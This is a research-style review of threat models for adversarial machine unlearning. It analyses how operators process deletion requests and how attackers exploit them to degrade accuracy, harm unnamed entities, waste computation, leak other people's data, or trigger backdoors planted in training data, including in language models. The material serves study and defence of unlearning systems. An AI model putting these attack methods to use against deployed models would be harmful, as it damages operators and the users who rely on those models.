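# Threat models for adversarial unlearning: number of removals, knowledge of the system and knowledge of the training set

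## How deletion requests change a trained model, and what an attacker wants from them

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained machine-learning model so that it behaves as if its developers had never used certain training data. A model is a program whose answers depend on a large set of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts those weights until the answers fit a collection of examples. Deleting an example from the collection afterwards does not change the weights, so the example still influences the model, and attackers can sometimes reconstruct training data from it. Unlearning aims to remove that influence, but it also gives people outside the organisation that runs the model (the operator) some control over how the model changes. An unlearning adversary is a party that chooses or influences deletion requests to harm the model or extract information.

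Operators receive deletion requests for several reasons. Privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation let people demand the erasure of their personal data, and *Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2021) notes that regulators have applied such rules to trained models as well as to stored records. Copyright is another reason. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) points out that operators in healthcare or navigation also have to remove wrong or outdated records to keep a model safe. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak, 2025) adds toxic content, biased data and examples that an attacker planted. It also notes that an operator may have to carry out a request it would much rather refuse. An adversary who looks like an ordinary data owner benefits from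 that obligation.

### Retraining as the reference

Let $M$ be a model trained on a training set $D$. The forget set $D_u$ is the part of $D$ that someone asks to have removed, and the retain set $D_r = D \setminus D_u$ is everything else. The obvious way to honour the request is to train a new model on $D_r$ alone. Jasiorski and colleagues call this new model $M_{Gold}$, the gold standard, and write $M'$ for the model that a less compute-intensive procedure produces instead.

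The operator cannot simply subtract a record from the weights. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) explain in *Machine Unlearning* that training proceeds in small steps, each starting from the result of the steps before it, so a record used early affects every later step. Training is also random. Two runs on identical data give different weights, so a difference between $M'$ and one particular $M_{Gold}$ does not show that the deletion failed. The comparison has to be between the probability distributions over the models that each procedure might produce.

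Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Unlearning*, a survey, turn this into a definition. Write $A$ for the training procedure, $U$ for the unlearning procedure, $P$ for the probability distribution of the resulting weights, and $K$ for a measure of the distance between two distributions. Unlearning is exact when

$$K\big(P(U(A(D), D, D_u)),\; P(A(D_r))\big) = 0,$$

that is, when its result has the same distribution as retraining without the forget set. It is approximate when the distance only has to stay below some tolerance. A weaker version of approximate unlearning compares the models' outputs and ignores the weights.

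Some approximate methods come with a proven limit on how far their results can differ from those of retraining. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) requires that, for every set of possible models, the probability of landing in that set after unlearning, divided by the probability after retraining, lies between $e^{-\epsilon}$ and $e^{\epsilon}$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, no outcome is more than about 10.5% more likely after unlearning than after retraining. For deep neural networks, proofs of this kind are mostly missing. There, "approximate" describes a weight update that takes less compute than retraining and aims to come close to its result, and whether it does has to be measured case by case.

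A model can still classify deleted data correctly after good unlearning. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, deleted 100 images of one class from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, and retrained the network without them. The retrained network misclassified 19.3% of the deleted images and 14.6% of ordinary test images. It could classify most of the deleted images correctly because it had trained on many similar ones. The error on the class reached 100% only when they deleted the entire class.

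### What a request sets off inside the system

The best-known exact method short of full retraining is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. Bourtoule and colleagues split the training set into separate shards and train one model on each, with no exchange of information between models. The system answers queries by majority vote among the models. Each shard is divided into slices, which the operator adds one at a time, training the model and saving its weights after each addition.

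When a deletion request arrives, the operator finds the shard and slice that contain the record, reloads the weights saved just before that slice was added to training, and retrains from there without the record. The models trained on other shards don't change. The unlearning is exact because none of the resulting models was trained on the deleted record.

How much retraining sharding avoids depends on where the requests fall. Eight randomly chosen records land, on average, in between six and seven of twenty shards, so about a third of the models must be retrained. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues measured a speed-up over full retraining of 4.63 times for eight requests on Purchase, a simple classification dataset, and 2.45 times for 18 requests on photographs of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a much harder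 image benchmark, the speed-up for 39 requests was only 1.36 times and accuracy fell by 19.45 points, though starting from pretrained models cut that loss to about two points. The gain from sharding disappears once requests outnumber shards by about three to one.

Gradient ascent is far cruder. Ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss, a measure of the model's error, and moves the weights in the direction that lowers it. Gradient ascent does the reverse on the forget set. For a single deleted example $x_f$, Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, use a rule that amounts to

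$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\, g_t,$$

where $w_t$ are the weights after $t$ steps, $\eta$ is the step size and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss on $x_f$ at the current weights. A request thus sets off a few steps of deliberate damage, aimed at the model's performance on $D_u$. In its plain form the procedure never looks at the retain set at all. A common variant alternates the ascent with ordinary descent steps on $D_r$, to repair what the ascent broke.

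It is hard to know when to stop ascent, because it has no natural end like the point in descent where the loss stops falling. In *Ascent Fails to Forget*, Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) ran both variants on CIFAR-10 with many settings and compared 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones. Most settings either barely changed the model or broke it. A few runs of the descent-ascent variant worked on one forget set, which held 0.2% of the data, and used roughly a quarter of the compute of retraining.

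Their explanation is that, when the forget set $D_u$ is chosen at random, a model that never saw it should do about as well on it as on fresh test data. They show that the chance of a gap larger than $\epsilon$ between the two accuracies is at most $2\exp(-2|D_u|\epsilon^2)$, so for 1,000 random records a gap of more than five percentage points has a probability below 1.4%. Pushing accuracy on $D_u$ far below test accuracy therefore moves the model away from $M_{Gold}$.

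The damage also tends to be greatest on retained examples that resemble the deleted ones. For a linear regression model, Dolgova and Stich prove that the extra error on a retained example $x_q$, compared with retraining, grows with $\langle x_q, x_f\rangle^2$, the squared overlap between that example and the deleted one. They found the same pattern in experiments with neural networks. After they used gradient ascent to delete the digit 9 from a handwriting classifier, accuracy fell most on the digits that the network represents most like a 9. An attacker could use this to harm a model's performance on some examples by requesting the deletion of similar ones.

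Influence updates try to calculate the right step in advance. Guo and colleagues start from the trained weights $w^*$ and compute

$$w^- = w^* + H^{-1}\Delta.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gradient of the removed record's loss, which measures how hard that record was pulling on the weights, and $H$ is the Hessian of the loss on the retained data, a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Dividing the pull by the curvature gives the distance the weights should move once the pull is gone. One can read it as a single step of gradient ascent whose length and direction the retained data determine, which supplies the stopping point that plain ascent lacks. (Jasiorski and colleagues print the update with a minus sign, but that is the shift from adding the record a second time.)

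A request sets off one gradient computation, one matrix inversion and one addition. The result is exact for least-squares regression. For other models a small error remains, which can reveal something about the deleted record, so Guo and colleagues hide it by adding a random term to the objective when the model is first trained. The errors accumulate, and the worst-case bound after $T$ removals is $T$ times the bound for one. The system keeps a running total, and when the total passes a threshold the operator has to retrain from scratch, which takes about a thousand times as long as an update. Two requests that look alike can therefore take very different amounts of time, depending partly on the data being removed.

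To derive Fisher updates, Golatkar and colleagues begin with a similar step and add random noise to cover its errors. In a deep network the Hessian is too large to compute, so they replace it with the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight. They find the diagonal too rough to calculate the step but good enough to scale the noise, so they drop the step. To handle a deletion request in a deep network, the operator therefore measures how much predictions on the retained data depend on each weight, then adds random noise to all the weights, the most to those that matter least for $D_r$. The noise obscures information about the deleted record that the weights might hold, but does not subtract the record's influence. It also makes the model less accurate. After the removal of 100 CIFAR-10 images, test error rose from 14.4%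 to 19.8%, compared with 14.6% for retraining.

### Which attacker, and what for

Liu and colleagues distinguish three roles a person can have in an unlearning system: contributing training data, requesting deletions and using the finished service. The unlearning adversary always makes or influences the deletion requests and may hold the other roles too.

The attacker considered here uses the deletion itself to do harm. Much of the research on attacks instead concerns an attacker who arrives after the deletion and tries to recover the deleted knowledge. In the relearning attack that *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) describes, the attacker uses a small sample of the forget set to try to restore what the operator erased from the model. This often works. When Golatkar and colleagues retrained their gradient-ascent networks on the deleted images, the networks quickly recovered perfect performance,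 which suggests that the information had never left the weights. A relearning attacker sends no deletion requests, and neither does an onlooker who compares the model before and after somebody else's deletion, so both pose a separate problem.

An adversary who does drive deletions may have any of five goals:

- It may want the model to become worse across the board, like the requester in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026), who looks for the deletions that degrade performance as much as possible.
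- It may want to harm one class or entity, as in the attack by Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, where permitted requests make a language model unreliable about a brand, a demographic group or a medical concept that no request ever named.
- It may want to awaken a hidden behaviour (a backdoor) that it planted during training, either by having clean data removed, as in *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025), or by withdrawing the samples that camouflaged the backdoor, as in *BadFU* (2025).
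- It may want to waste the operator's computation, for which Marchant and colleagues design training data whose removal pushes the error total over the threshold and forces full retraining.
- It may want to learn about other people's data, which Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, show to be possible for someone who deletes only records of their own.

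Jasiorski and colleagues, whose classification of adversaries the later sections follow, formalize only the general accuracy goal. Their adversary is an algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ that tries to minimize $Accuracy(\mathcal{A}(M))$, within limits on how much it can delete and how much it knows. Applying these limits to the other goals requires care, because attacks with different goals do not all exploit the same weakness.

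Even exact unlearning does not stop an attacker from achieving two of these goals. Suppose an operator holds five salaries, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, and publishes the median, 50. Alice, who earns 70, asks for deletion. The operator recomputes perfectly on the remaining four and, taking the lower of the two middle values, publishes 40, the salary of someone who did not request deletion. Because an exact median was never very private, Cohen and colleagues construct a task that an operator can perform once with strong privacy protection. They show that under perfect retraining an attacker can still recover almost the whole dataset by deleting some of its own records, and that the number of deletions needed grows only very slowly with the size of the dataset. Exact unlearning also fails to stop camouflaged backdoors. Once the camouflage is deleted, correct retraining produces a model trained on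 the clean data and the poison, which is what the attacker wanted.

Harm to an entity that the deletion request doesn't name has a different cause. Li and colleagues trace it to overlap between the model's internal representations of different entities, so that an update aimed at one shifts the other. Retraining without the requested data should leave the unnamed entity largely intact, since everything the model learned about it is still in $D_r$. The attack by Marchant and colleagues also depends on how the operator handles requests, because it needs a system that alternates between quick updates and full retraining, which takes more compute. If the operator always retrains, the attacker can't trigger extra computation, but only because every request already uses the maximum.

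Removing data and updating the model approximately can both reduce general accuracy. Even a perfectly retrained model gets worse if too much data is removed, or if the most typical examples are, as Bourtoule and colleagues acknowledge. An approximate update adds its own error, which can be large even without an attacker. *Confess What You Know* (2026) reports that when a forget set fails to match what a language model has actually memorised, unlearning becomes unstable and overall performance drops.

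## The classification and its terms

The adversary of Jasiorski and colleagues tries to minimize $Accuracy(\mathcal{A}(M))$, the accuracy of the model that remains after its deletions, or the expected accuracy if its algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ makes random choices. Four limits determine what it can do:

- The number of elements that the operator unlearns.
- The fraction of elements that the adversary can indicate for removal. This matters because some deletions do more damage than others.
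- Knowledge of the system. A system-agnostic adversary has no access to the model. An output-aware adversary can submit inputs of its choice and see how the model classifies them. A parameter-aware adversary can read the weights, both before and after unlearning.
- Knowledge of the training set. A blind adversary does not know the training set, an adversary with a known training set does, and an adversary with a selected training set can add elements to it.

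The "fraction" could mean the adversary's share of all removals or the share of the training set that the adversary may name for removal. Under the first reading, if an operator deletes 10,000 records in a month and the adversary picked 100 of them, the fraction is 1%. Jasiorski and colleagues do not choose between these readings, though they stress that in a large system malicious requests will arrive mixed with ordinary ones.

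In the work of Li and colleagues, the attacker can only request the deletion of entities in a removable set $U$, for which the operator accepts deletion requests. The size of $U$ determines how many candidates the attacker can choose from. An attacker with a large budget and a tiny $U$ is very different from one that can name anything but only ten times. The deletion budget $k$, the share of all removals that the adversary chooses, and the pool it chooses from are therefore worth stating separately.

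### Blind, known and selected

"Blind" refers only to an attacker's ignorance of the training data, but it is the term most likely to mislead because it suggests that the attacker cannot see the model. An attacker who has downloaded all of a model's weights but knows nothing about its training set is both blind and parameter-aware. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) treats this attacker as a separate case, with full knowledge of the architecture and parameters but only public or synthetic data. The opposite attacker knows which public dataset a company used but cannot query the resulting model.

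Jasiorski and colleagues run into this problem themselves when they summarize their experiments. They rate the parameter-aware adversary far above a blind one, but "parameter-aware" describes access to the model and "blind" describes ignorance of the data, so it is unclear which capability made the difference.

"Selected training set" and "chosen training set" are two names for the same setting. Jasiorski and colleagues first use "known training set" for an adversary who knows the whole training set and later for one who knows only part of it. A person who knows that a company trained on their own photograph knows part of the training set, and so does an insider with a copy of all but one of the records. The term is therefore useful only if one also states how much the adversary knows.

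Even a blind adversary knows something about the training data. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a survey of attacks on machine learning, point out that an attacker who knows a model's task also knows roughly what data it was trained on. For example, a network that tells animals apart was trained on pictures of animals, so the attacker can collect similar pictures. The scheme has no level for an adversary who has plenty of similar data but none of the actual records, and other papers do not clearly separate the two either. In *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, the attacker "with training data" holds a few samples from the same distribution as the training data. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a review of attacks on image classifiers, puts attackers with the real training data and attackers with data from the same distribution in a single category.

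This may be reasonable for attacks on image classifiers, but the difference matters for deletion requests, because nobody can delete a picture that only resembles a training picture. An attacker with similar data can work out what sort of record would hurt the model most if removed, but must still find such a record in $D$ and get the operator to remove it.

### Why more capability never lowers the best achievable damage

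An adversary can always ignore something it knows or leave a power unused. Write $c$ for an adversary's capabilities on all four limits, and $S(c)$ for the set of attack algorithms that those capabilities permit. The best achievable damage is

$$V(c) = \sup_{\mathcal{A} \in S(c)} \Big( Accuracy(M) - \mathbb{E}\big[Accuracy(\mathcal{A}(M))\big] \Big),$$

where the supremum is the highest value that permitted algorithms can reach or come arbitrarily close to. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* defines an optimal requester in the same way, as a supremum over all requesters with deletion budget $k$. If $c'$ is at least as generous as $c$ on every limit, then every algorithm in $S(c)$ is also in $S(c')$. The supremum over a larger set cannot be smaller, so $V(c) \le V(c')$.

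For most of the limits, the stronger adversary can clearly imitate the weaker one. An adversary with the weights can run the model to get its outputs, and one who can add training data can choose not to. For the deletion budget, this works only if the budget is a maximum. If the adversary had to use all of it, the extra removals could help the operator. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* reports that accuracy rose after the first 1,000 deletions with two approximate unlearning methods, probably because the updates amounted to further training.

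The share of removals is harder to handle, because an adversary who takes over requests that ordinary users would have made can match their effect only if it knows what those users would have requested. The operator also has to treat both adversaries alike. If it watches data contributors more closely than other people, an adversary who can contribute data might do worse than one who cannot.

Extra capability may also give the requester no advantage, since $V(c)$ and $V(c')$ can be equal. For example, under full retraining, a requester who knows the whole training set and can compute the best set of deletions in advance gains nothing from seeing how the model changes between requests.

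All of this concerns the best possible attack, which Jasiorski and colleagues concede may be impossible to find in practice. Real attacks often do not follow this order. One requester in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* used a separate sample of images to estimate how much each training image contributed to accuracy, then requested deletion of the most valuable ones first. This did less damage than choosing images at random, which requires no information. The likely reason is that the estimates were very noisy.

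Suya and colleagues found similar reversals among attacks that alter an image slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. They adapted one attack to use the model's confidence in its top answer as well as the answer itself, and it mostly did worse than an existing attack that doesn't use the confidence. They also re-examined a published attack that uses surrogates, models similar to the target that the attacker runs locally. It needed 1,242 queries on average, compared with 2,317 for an older attack without surrogates. But the older attack needed only 117 when Suya and colleagues let it start from altered images made with the same surrogates, so the original comparison had confused the value of the extra information with the quality of the attack.

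*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) uses the order as a diagnostic test. Attacks that use only a model's outputs are a subset of those available to someone who can see inside it, so they should do no better. If they do, the defence has probably made the model's gradients useless to attackers without making the model more robust. Similarly, if a deletion attack works worse with the weights than without them, the attack is poor, and its weak results should not reassure the operator.

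The order is only partial. For example, a blind adversary who can read the weights cannot imitate one who knows the entire training set but can only query the model, and the second cannot imitate the first. Which of them can do more damage may depend on the unlearning method. Three levels of system knowledge and three of data knowledge give nine combinations and 36 pairs. Nine of those pairs have no ranking even with equal budgets. Unequal budgets produce many more unranked pairs, such as an adversary who knows nothing but can make 1,000 deletions and one who knows everything but can make only ten.

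The levels also describe only an adversary's starting point. Suya and colleagues discuss how attackers can use queries to build a copy of a model or recover data similar to its training data, though one such method needs at least four million queries for a model trained on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues describe a less demanding method, in which a black-box attacker examines a surrogate from the same model family to estimate which removable entities overlap with its targets. An attacker with the weights could measure this overlap directly.

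### Read access and write access

The count of nine unrankable pairs relies on the doubtful assumption that blind, known and selected are ordered levels, each including the one below. Knowing the training set means having read access and adding to it means having write access, and an adversary can have one without the other. Anyone can download CIFAR-10 and view every image, but an outsider cannot add one to the copy a company trains on. A person who uploads photographs to a service that trains on them adds to the training set without seeing anyone else's pictures.

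Adversaries who can add records to the training set know the records they contributed, so they also count as knowing the training set if "known" can mean knowing part of it. They are not necessarily stronger than adversaries who can only read it. Someone who contributed ten of 50,000 records has not seen the other 49,990 and cannot search them for the records whose removal would do most harm. An adversary who has read all 50,000 can do that without having contributed any. Write access therefore ranks above read access only when the adversary who can write has also read at least as much of the training set as the one who can only read.

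Other classifications keep reading and writing apart. Biggio and Roli write an attacker's knowledge as

$$\theta = (\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, f, w),$$

that is, the training data, the features that the model uses, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. They treat the power to manipulate data as a separate matter, and call an attack causative if the attacker can alter the training data and exploratory if it can alter only the inputs to the finished model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), likewise lists control over training data as a capability, apart from knowledge. It also asks whether the attacker controls the labels. A contributor who can supply a picture but not the label attached to it has less power than one who can supply both, and the word "selected" covers them equally.

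Separating the two kinds of access, with only two levels each, and combining them with the three levels of system knowledge gives twelve combinations. These form 66 pairs, and in 24 of them neither combination ranks above the other. The separation also matters for defence. Keeping the training data secret removes read access but doesn't stop hostile contributors, and screening contributions doesn't protect against an attacker who already has a copy of the data.

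### White-box, grey-box and black-box attackers

Most of the literature uses the older labels white-box, grey-box and black-box. For Liu and colleagues, a white-box attacker knows the architecture, the parameters, the training and unlearning algorithms and the data. A grey-box attacker knows some of these, and a black-box attacker has no knowledge of the model and cannot access or modify its training process. NIST uses the labels in much the same way but states that a black-box attacker may be able to query the model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of unlearning in language models, defines the labels mainly by access to the model. In the survey, a black-box attacker can only send queries, and a white-box attacker has full access to the weights and internal activity. A grey-box attacker can send queries and also knows some structural detail,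 such as the architecture or the fact that the operator applied a particular unlearning procedure.

Applied to the same five adversaries, these definitions give different results:

| What the adversary has | Jasiorski and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | NIST | Shankar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training set, but no access to the model | system-agnostic, known | grey-box | grey-box | no label |
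| Queries only | output-aware, blind | black-box | black-box | black-box |
| Queries, the architecture and the unlearning algorithm | output-aware, blind | grey-box | grey-box | grey-box |
| The weights, but no training data | parameter-aware, blind | grey-box | grey-box | white-box |
| The weights, the algorithms and the whole training set | parameter-aware, known | white-box | white-box | white-box |

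Grey-box is the least informative label. As Liu and colleagues and NIST define it, it covers both an adversary who has the data but not the model and one who has the model but not the data. These two adversaries cannot be ranked against each other, and they call for different defences. The scheme of Jasiorski and colleagues separates them, but it groups an adversary who can only send queries with one who also knows the architecture and the unlearning algorithm. The older labels are more precise about that difference.

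The term "black-box" covers attackers with very different knowledge. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) and *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) both study attackers who query a model before and after unlearning to find out whether a given record was in the training set, and both call the attacker's access black-box. In *Dual-View Inference Attack*, the attacker requests the deletion itself, knows the data distribution, the architecture and the training and unlearning procedures, and lacks only the parameters. In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, the attacker knows neither the architecture nor the unlearning algorithm, cannot interfere with the unlearning, and has a dataset that may come from a different distribution. These differences would make it hard to interpret a gap between the two attacks' success rates.

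Suya and colleagues replace the single label with four questions: whether the attacker can query the model interactively, how detailed the answers are, how closely the attacker's own data resembles the training data, and how much data the attacker has. The term "output-aware" doesn't distinguish between levels of detail in the answers, which alone can greatly affect an attack's success. With 10,000 queries, the best attack using only the predicted label succeeded 20% of the time, while attacks using the model's confidence in every class almost always succeeded.

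Liu and colleagues record some of this information as attacker roles. Their table of attacks classes one attack as black-box although the attacker queries the model to craft its deletion requests. The table accounts for the queries in its roles column, by listing the attacker as a user of the finished service. The same column covers poisoned training data, under the role of data contributor. The roles therefore convey what Jasiorski and colleagues express with "output-aware" and "selected", and readers need both the roles and the knowledge labels to see what an attacker can do.

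The survey by Liu and colleagues gives more detail on goals. It distinguishes untargeted attacks, which cause errors of any kind (G1), targeted attacks, which cause particular errors or behaviour (G2), privacy leakage (G3) and everything else (G4), such as making unlearning take more computation or making the model less fair. The formula of Jasiorski and colleagues covers only G1. An adversary who corrupts a model's answers about one medical condition might barely change its overall accuracy, so by that formula the attack would have achieved almost nothing.

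The four goals do not fit every attack. Liu and colleagues define G3 as learning about the data that somebody asked to have removed, which leaves out the attack that reconstructs other people's undeleted records. They also do not classify attacks by the number of deletions. Two attacks could have identical entries in their table even if one requires a single deletion and the other requires deleting a third of the training set, a difference an operator would surely want to know about.

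*How Secure Is Forgetting?* (Shafi K. P., Nocera and colleagues, 2025) sorts the literature by type of attack, such as backdoors or membership inference, and gives even less information about what the attacker needs. It lists the attack by Marchant and colleagues under backdoors, though that attack is meant to waste the operator's computation.

### What the four limits leave out

The expression $Accuracy(\mathcal{A}(M))$ includes the model and the adversary but not the procedure that turns a deletion request into an update, and none of the four limits concerns knowledge of that procedure. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) explicitly assumes an attacker who knows the training and unlearning algorithms but sees only the final unlearned model. The attacker can therefore train shadow models, which imitate the target, and run the same unlearning on them.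 Because the attacker chose what to delete from the shadow models, it can learn what traces a deletion leaves. An adversary who wants to reduce accuracy could use shadow models to try out many sets of deletions before requesting any.

Such a rehearsal is valuable because unlearning methods react very differently to the same requests. In *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, deleting 9,000 of 25,000 images in order of their estimated value lowered the model's accuracy by more than four percentage points under full retraining. The same strategy did not appear to reduce accuracy with SCRUB, an approximate method that trains the model to keep behaving like the original except on the forget set. An adversary who did not know which method the operator used could therefore use all its allowed deletions without reducing accuracy.

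The notation also treats the forget set $D_u$ as part of $D$, which is guaranteed only if the operator checks. Jasiorski and colleagues mention an attack in which the attacker requests the unlearning of data the model never trained on. They note that hash-checking would prevent this. The operator would compare a short digital fingerprint of each requested record with the fingerprints of the training data.

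Liu and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, in which the attacker prepares nothing during training, from preconditioned attacks, in which the attacker first manipulates the training data. In discussing defences, they assume that the requests in direct attacks concern data from outside the training set, which a membership check would catch. They overlook the adversary who prepares nothing and requests the removal of genuine training records, which would pass the check. This is the simplest case in the scheme of Jasiorski and colleagues.

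The scheme also does not specify whether the adversary can react between requests. This affects the meaning of "parameter-aware", since a parameter-aware adversary sees the weights both before and after unlearning. If its only aim is to reduce accuracy, the weights after unlearning are useful only while it still has deletions left to request, so they do not help an adversary that has to send all its requests at once.

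## The number of removals, and how many of them the adversary chooses

Suppose an operator removes $m$ records from a training set of $n$, and an adversary chose $k$ of them from the records it could name. The adversary's share of the removals is then $k/m$. If some records are harder to get removed than others, $k$ becomes a limit on the adversary's total effort, as in a knapsack problem, rather than a count of records.

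Deletions chosen by an adversary can change a model more than the same number of random deletions. Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, consider a model that only estimates the average of a set of 0s and 1s. If 500 of 1,000 records are 1s, the estimate is 0.5. Deleting 100 records at random leaves it close to 0.5, but an adversary who deletes 100 of the 1s lowers it to 400/900, or about 0.44.

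Removals by ordinary users can increase or reduce the attack's effect. If 300 users leave at random before the attack, about 350 of the remaining 700 records are 1s, and the same 100 deletions lower the estimate to 250/600, about 0.42. Each deletion has a larger effect because the dataset is smaller. If the 300 leave at random after the attack, the estimate stays near 0.44. But if 100 people whose records are 0s happen to leave, the estimate returns to exactly 0.5, which cancels the attack's effect.

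Jasiorski and colleagues suggest that, in real models, ordinary requests might strengthen an attack by removing more of the model's knowledge, or might stabilise the model and thwart the attack. They tested neither possibility and list the question as future work. The effect is even harder to predict with approximate unlearning, because every request triggers an update, no matter who sent it, and the updates can accumulate errors or act as extra training.

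### Removing records at random

Jasiorski and colleagues first tested removals that no adversary had chosen. They used MNIST (handwritten digits) with a small network, CIFAR-10 with a pretrained ResNet-50, and AFHQ (animal faces in three classes) with a pretrained EfficientNet-B0. Before any removal, the models classified 98.98%, 95.27% and 99.80% of test images correctly. They then removed 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of the training images at random and compared full retraining, SISA with three shards of five slices each, Fisher updates and influence updates.

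Retraining lost almost no accuracy, even at 30%. SISA lost accuracy steadily as the fraction grew, which is unsurprising because each of its three models starts with only a third of the data.

The Fisher updates destroyed the models at the first step, when 5% of the data was removed. Accuracy fell to 10.1% on MNIST, 10.0% on CIFAR-10 and 33.5% on AFHQ, about what a model gets by giving the same answer every time. Adjusting the noise level and batch sizes didn't prevent this. Because accuracy was already this low at 5%, we can't tell from this result how the damage grows with the number of removals. The damage is also much worse than what Golatkar and colleagues measured after removing 100 images. One possible reason is that Jasiorski and colleagues split each deletion set into batches and updated the model once per batch, which would add noise with every update.

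Influence updates did better on MNIST, where accuracy fell from 97.8% after 5% removal to 94.1% after 30%. On CIFAR-10, the settings of the update mattered more than the number of images removed. Across settings, accuracy ranged from 16.5% to 88.3% with 5% removed, and from 81.5% to 93.5% with 20% removed. Jasiorski and colleagues left out AFHQ because the update took longer than retraining at every reasonable setting.

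An adversary with no knowledge who deletes points at random therefore gains almost nothing if the operator retrains, even after deleting 30% of the data. If the operator instead uses a badly tuned approximate update, random deletions may damage the model even when nobody intends harm.

### Twenty-five chosen images

In the second group of experiments, Jasiorski and colleagues removed 25 images, less than 0.1% of the training images on MNIST. They trained on 70% of the data and held back the rest for the defence described below. In the basic version, all 25 images came from one class: the digit 7 on MNIST, deer on CIFAR-10 and wildlife on AFHQ. On MNIST they also tried removing the "worst 25 logits", presumably the images for which the model gave the correct class the lowest raw scores (logits). They ran each approximate method five times.

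| Images removed | Accuracy before removal | Retraining | Fisher, mean (standard deviation) | Influence, mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 25 sevens | 99.02% | 98.87% | 84.28% (4.44) | 90.89% (1.24) |
| MNIST, worst 25 logits | 99.02% | 98.72% | 82.37% (7.94) | 10.89% (21.10) |
| CIFAR-10, 25 deer | 91.51% | 90.97% | 61.68% (27.92) | 80.30% (0.12) |
| AFHQ, 25 wildlife | 99.33% | 99.40% | 95.85% (3.30) | 91.27% (6.89) |

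For their main comparison, Jasiorski and colleagues used the run closest to the mean in each condition. In those runs, switching from 25 sevens to the worst 25 logits lowered accuracy from 90.16% to 11.71% with influence updates and from 84.36% to 78.19% with Fisher updates.

The Fisher difference is weak evidence. The means differ by 1.9 points, and the standard deviations over five runs are 4.4 and 7.9 points, so chance could easily explain it. The influence difference is about 80 points and hard to attribute to chance, although one of the figures behind it must be wrong. If five accuracies average 10.89% and one of them is 11.71%, their standard deviation can be at most about 18.5 points, even if three of the runs misclassified every image. The reported standard deviation of 21.10 may be a misprint for 2.11.

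The choice of images may matter much more for influence updates than for Fisher updates because of how each method uses the removed records. An influence update moves the weights in proportion to the gradients of those records, which depend on how wrong the model is. With the usual classification loss, the gradient with respect to the correct class's logit has a size of one minus the probability that the model gives that class. That is 0.01 when the model gives the correct class 99% and 0.9 when it gives it 10%, so 25 badly classified images can move the weights much further than 25 ordinary sevens. A Fisher update in a deep network only adds noise, scaled by the retained data, so it barely matters which 25 images the adversary names. Jasiorski and colleagues don't offer or test this explanation, but it fits their numbers.

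### Is the parameter-aware adversary much stronger?

These experiments don't support Jasiorski and colleagues' conclusion that a parameter-aware adversary is much stronger than a blind one. The successful attack needs the training images and access to the model's outputs. An adversary who can submit those images and read the logits can find the worst 25 without seeing the weights. Even a service that returns only labels would reveal which training images the model gets wrong. The experiments include no attack that uses the weights for anything beyond computing outputs.

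The weaker adversary in the comparison isn't clearly blind either, because someone has to know which records are sevens to name 25 of them. Random removal is truly blind. Removing 5% of the MNIST images at random, about 3,000, left influence unlearning with 97.8% accuracy, while removing 25 sevens left it with 90.9%. However, the two experiments used very different settings for the influence update. Jasiorski and colleagues explain that they chose the later settings so that unlearning would have a measurable effect without collapsing the model, so some of the damage from removing 25 sevens comes from tuning.

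The two MNIST conditions with 25 images used the same settings, so they can be compared fairly. They show that the adversary's choice of records can matter enormously, at least with one update method on one easy dataset. When the model was retrained instead, removing the 25 images with the worst logits lowered accuracy by only 0.15 points more than removing the sevens, or 15 extra errors in 10,000 images, so almost all the harm came from the update rather than the missing data.

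### Healing, and what it costs

Jasiorski and colleagues propose a defence called "healing", in which the operator replaces each removed record with a similar one. The operator sets aside some spare records before training. When someone requests the deletion of a record $z$, the operator unlearns $z$ and finds the closest spare. If the distance is below a threshold $\delta$, the operator trains the model a little further with that spare and removes it from the set of spares. In a stricter version, the twins strategy, the operator finds a substitute for a record in advance, and may refuse to train on the record until it has one.

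To test this, they fine-tuned the damaged models on the retained data, with or without 25 twins from the 30% they had held back. They found the twins using up to four similarity measures, two comparing pixels and two comparing the network's internal features. Accuracy recovered well. On CIFAR-10, for example, the representative Fisher model's accuracy rose from 66.76% to 91.41%, slightly above the retrained model's 90.97%.

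Most of that recovery seems to come from the fine-tuning rather than the twins. After the longer fine-tuning, a version with twins had the best accuracy in four of six cases, and plain fine-tuning had the best in the other two. But each case compared three or four versions with twins to only one without, so even if twins made no difference, a version with twins would be expected to have the best accuracy in four to five of the six cases.

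The worst-logits experiment is a better test because it compares twins with randomly chosen replacements. Twins did better in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, after an influence update and five epochs (passes through the data) of fine-tuning, random replacements brought the model back to 92.65% and the best twins only to 87.73%.

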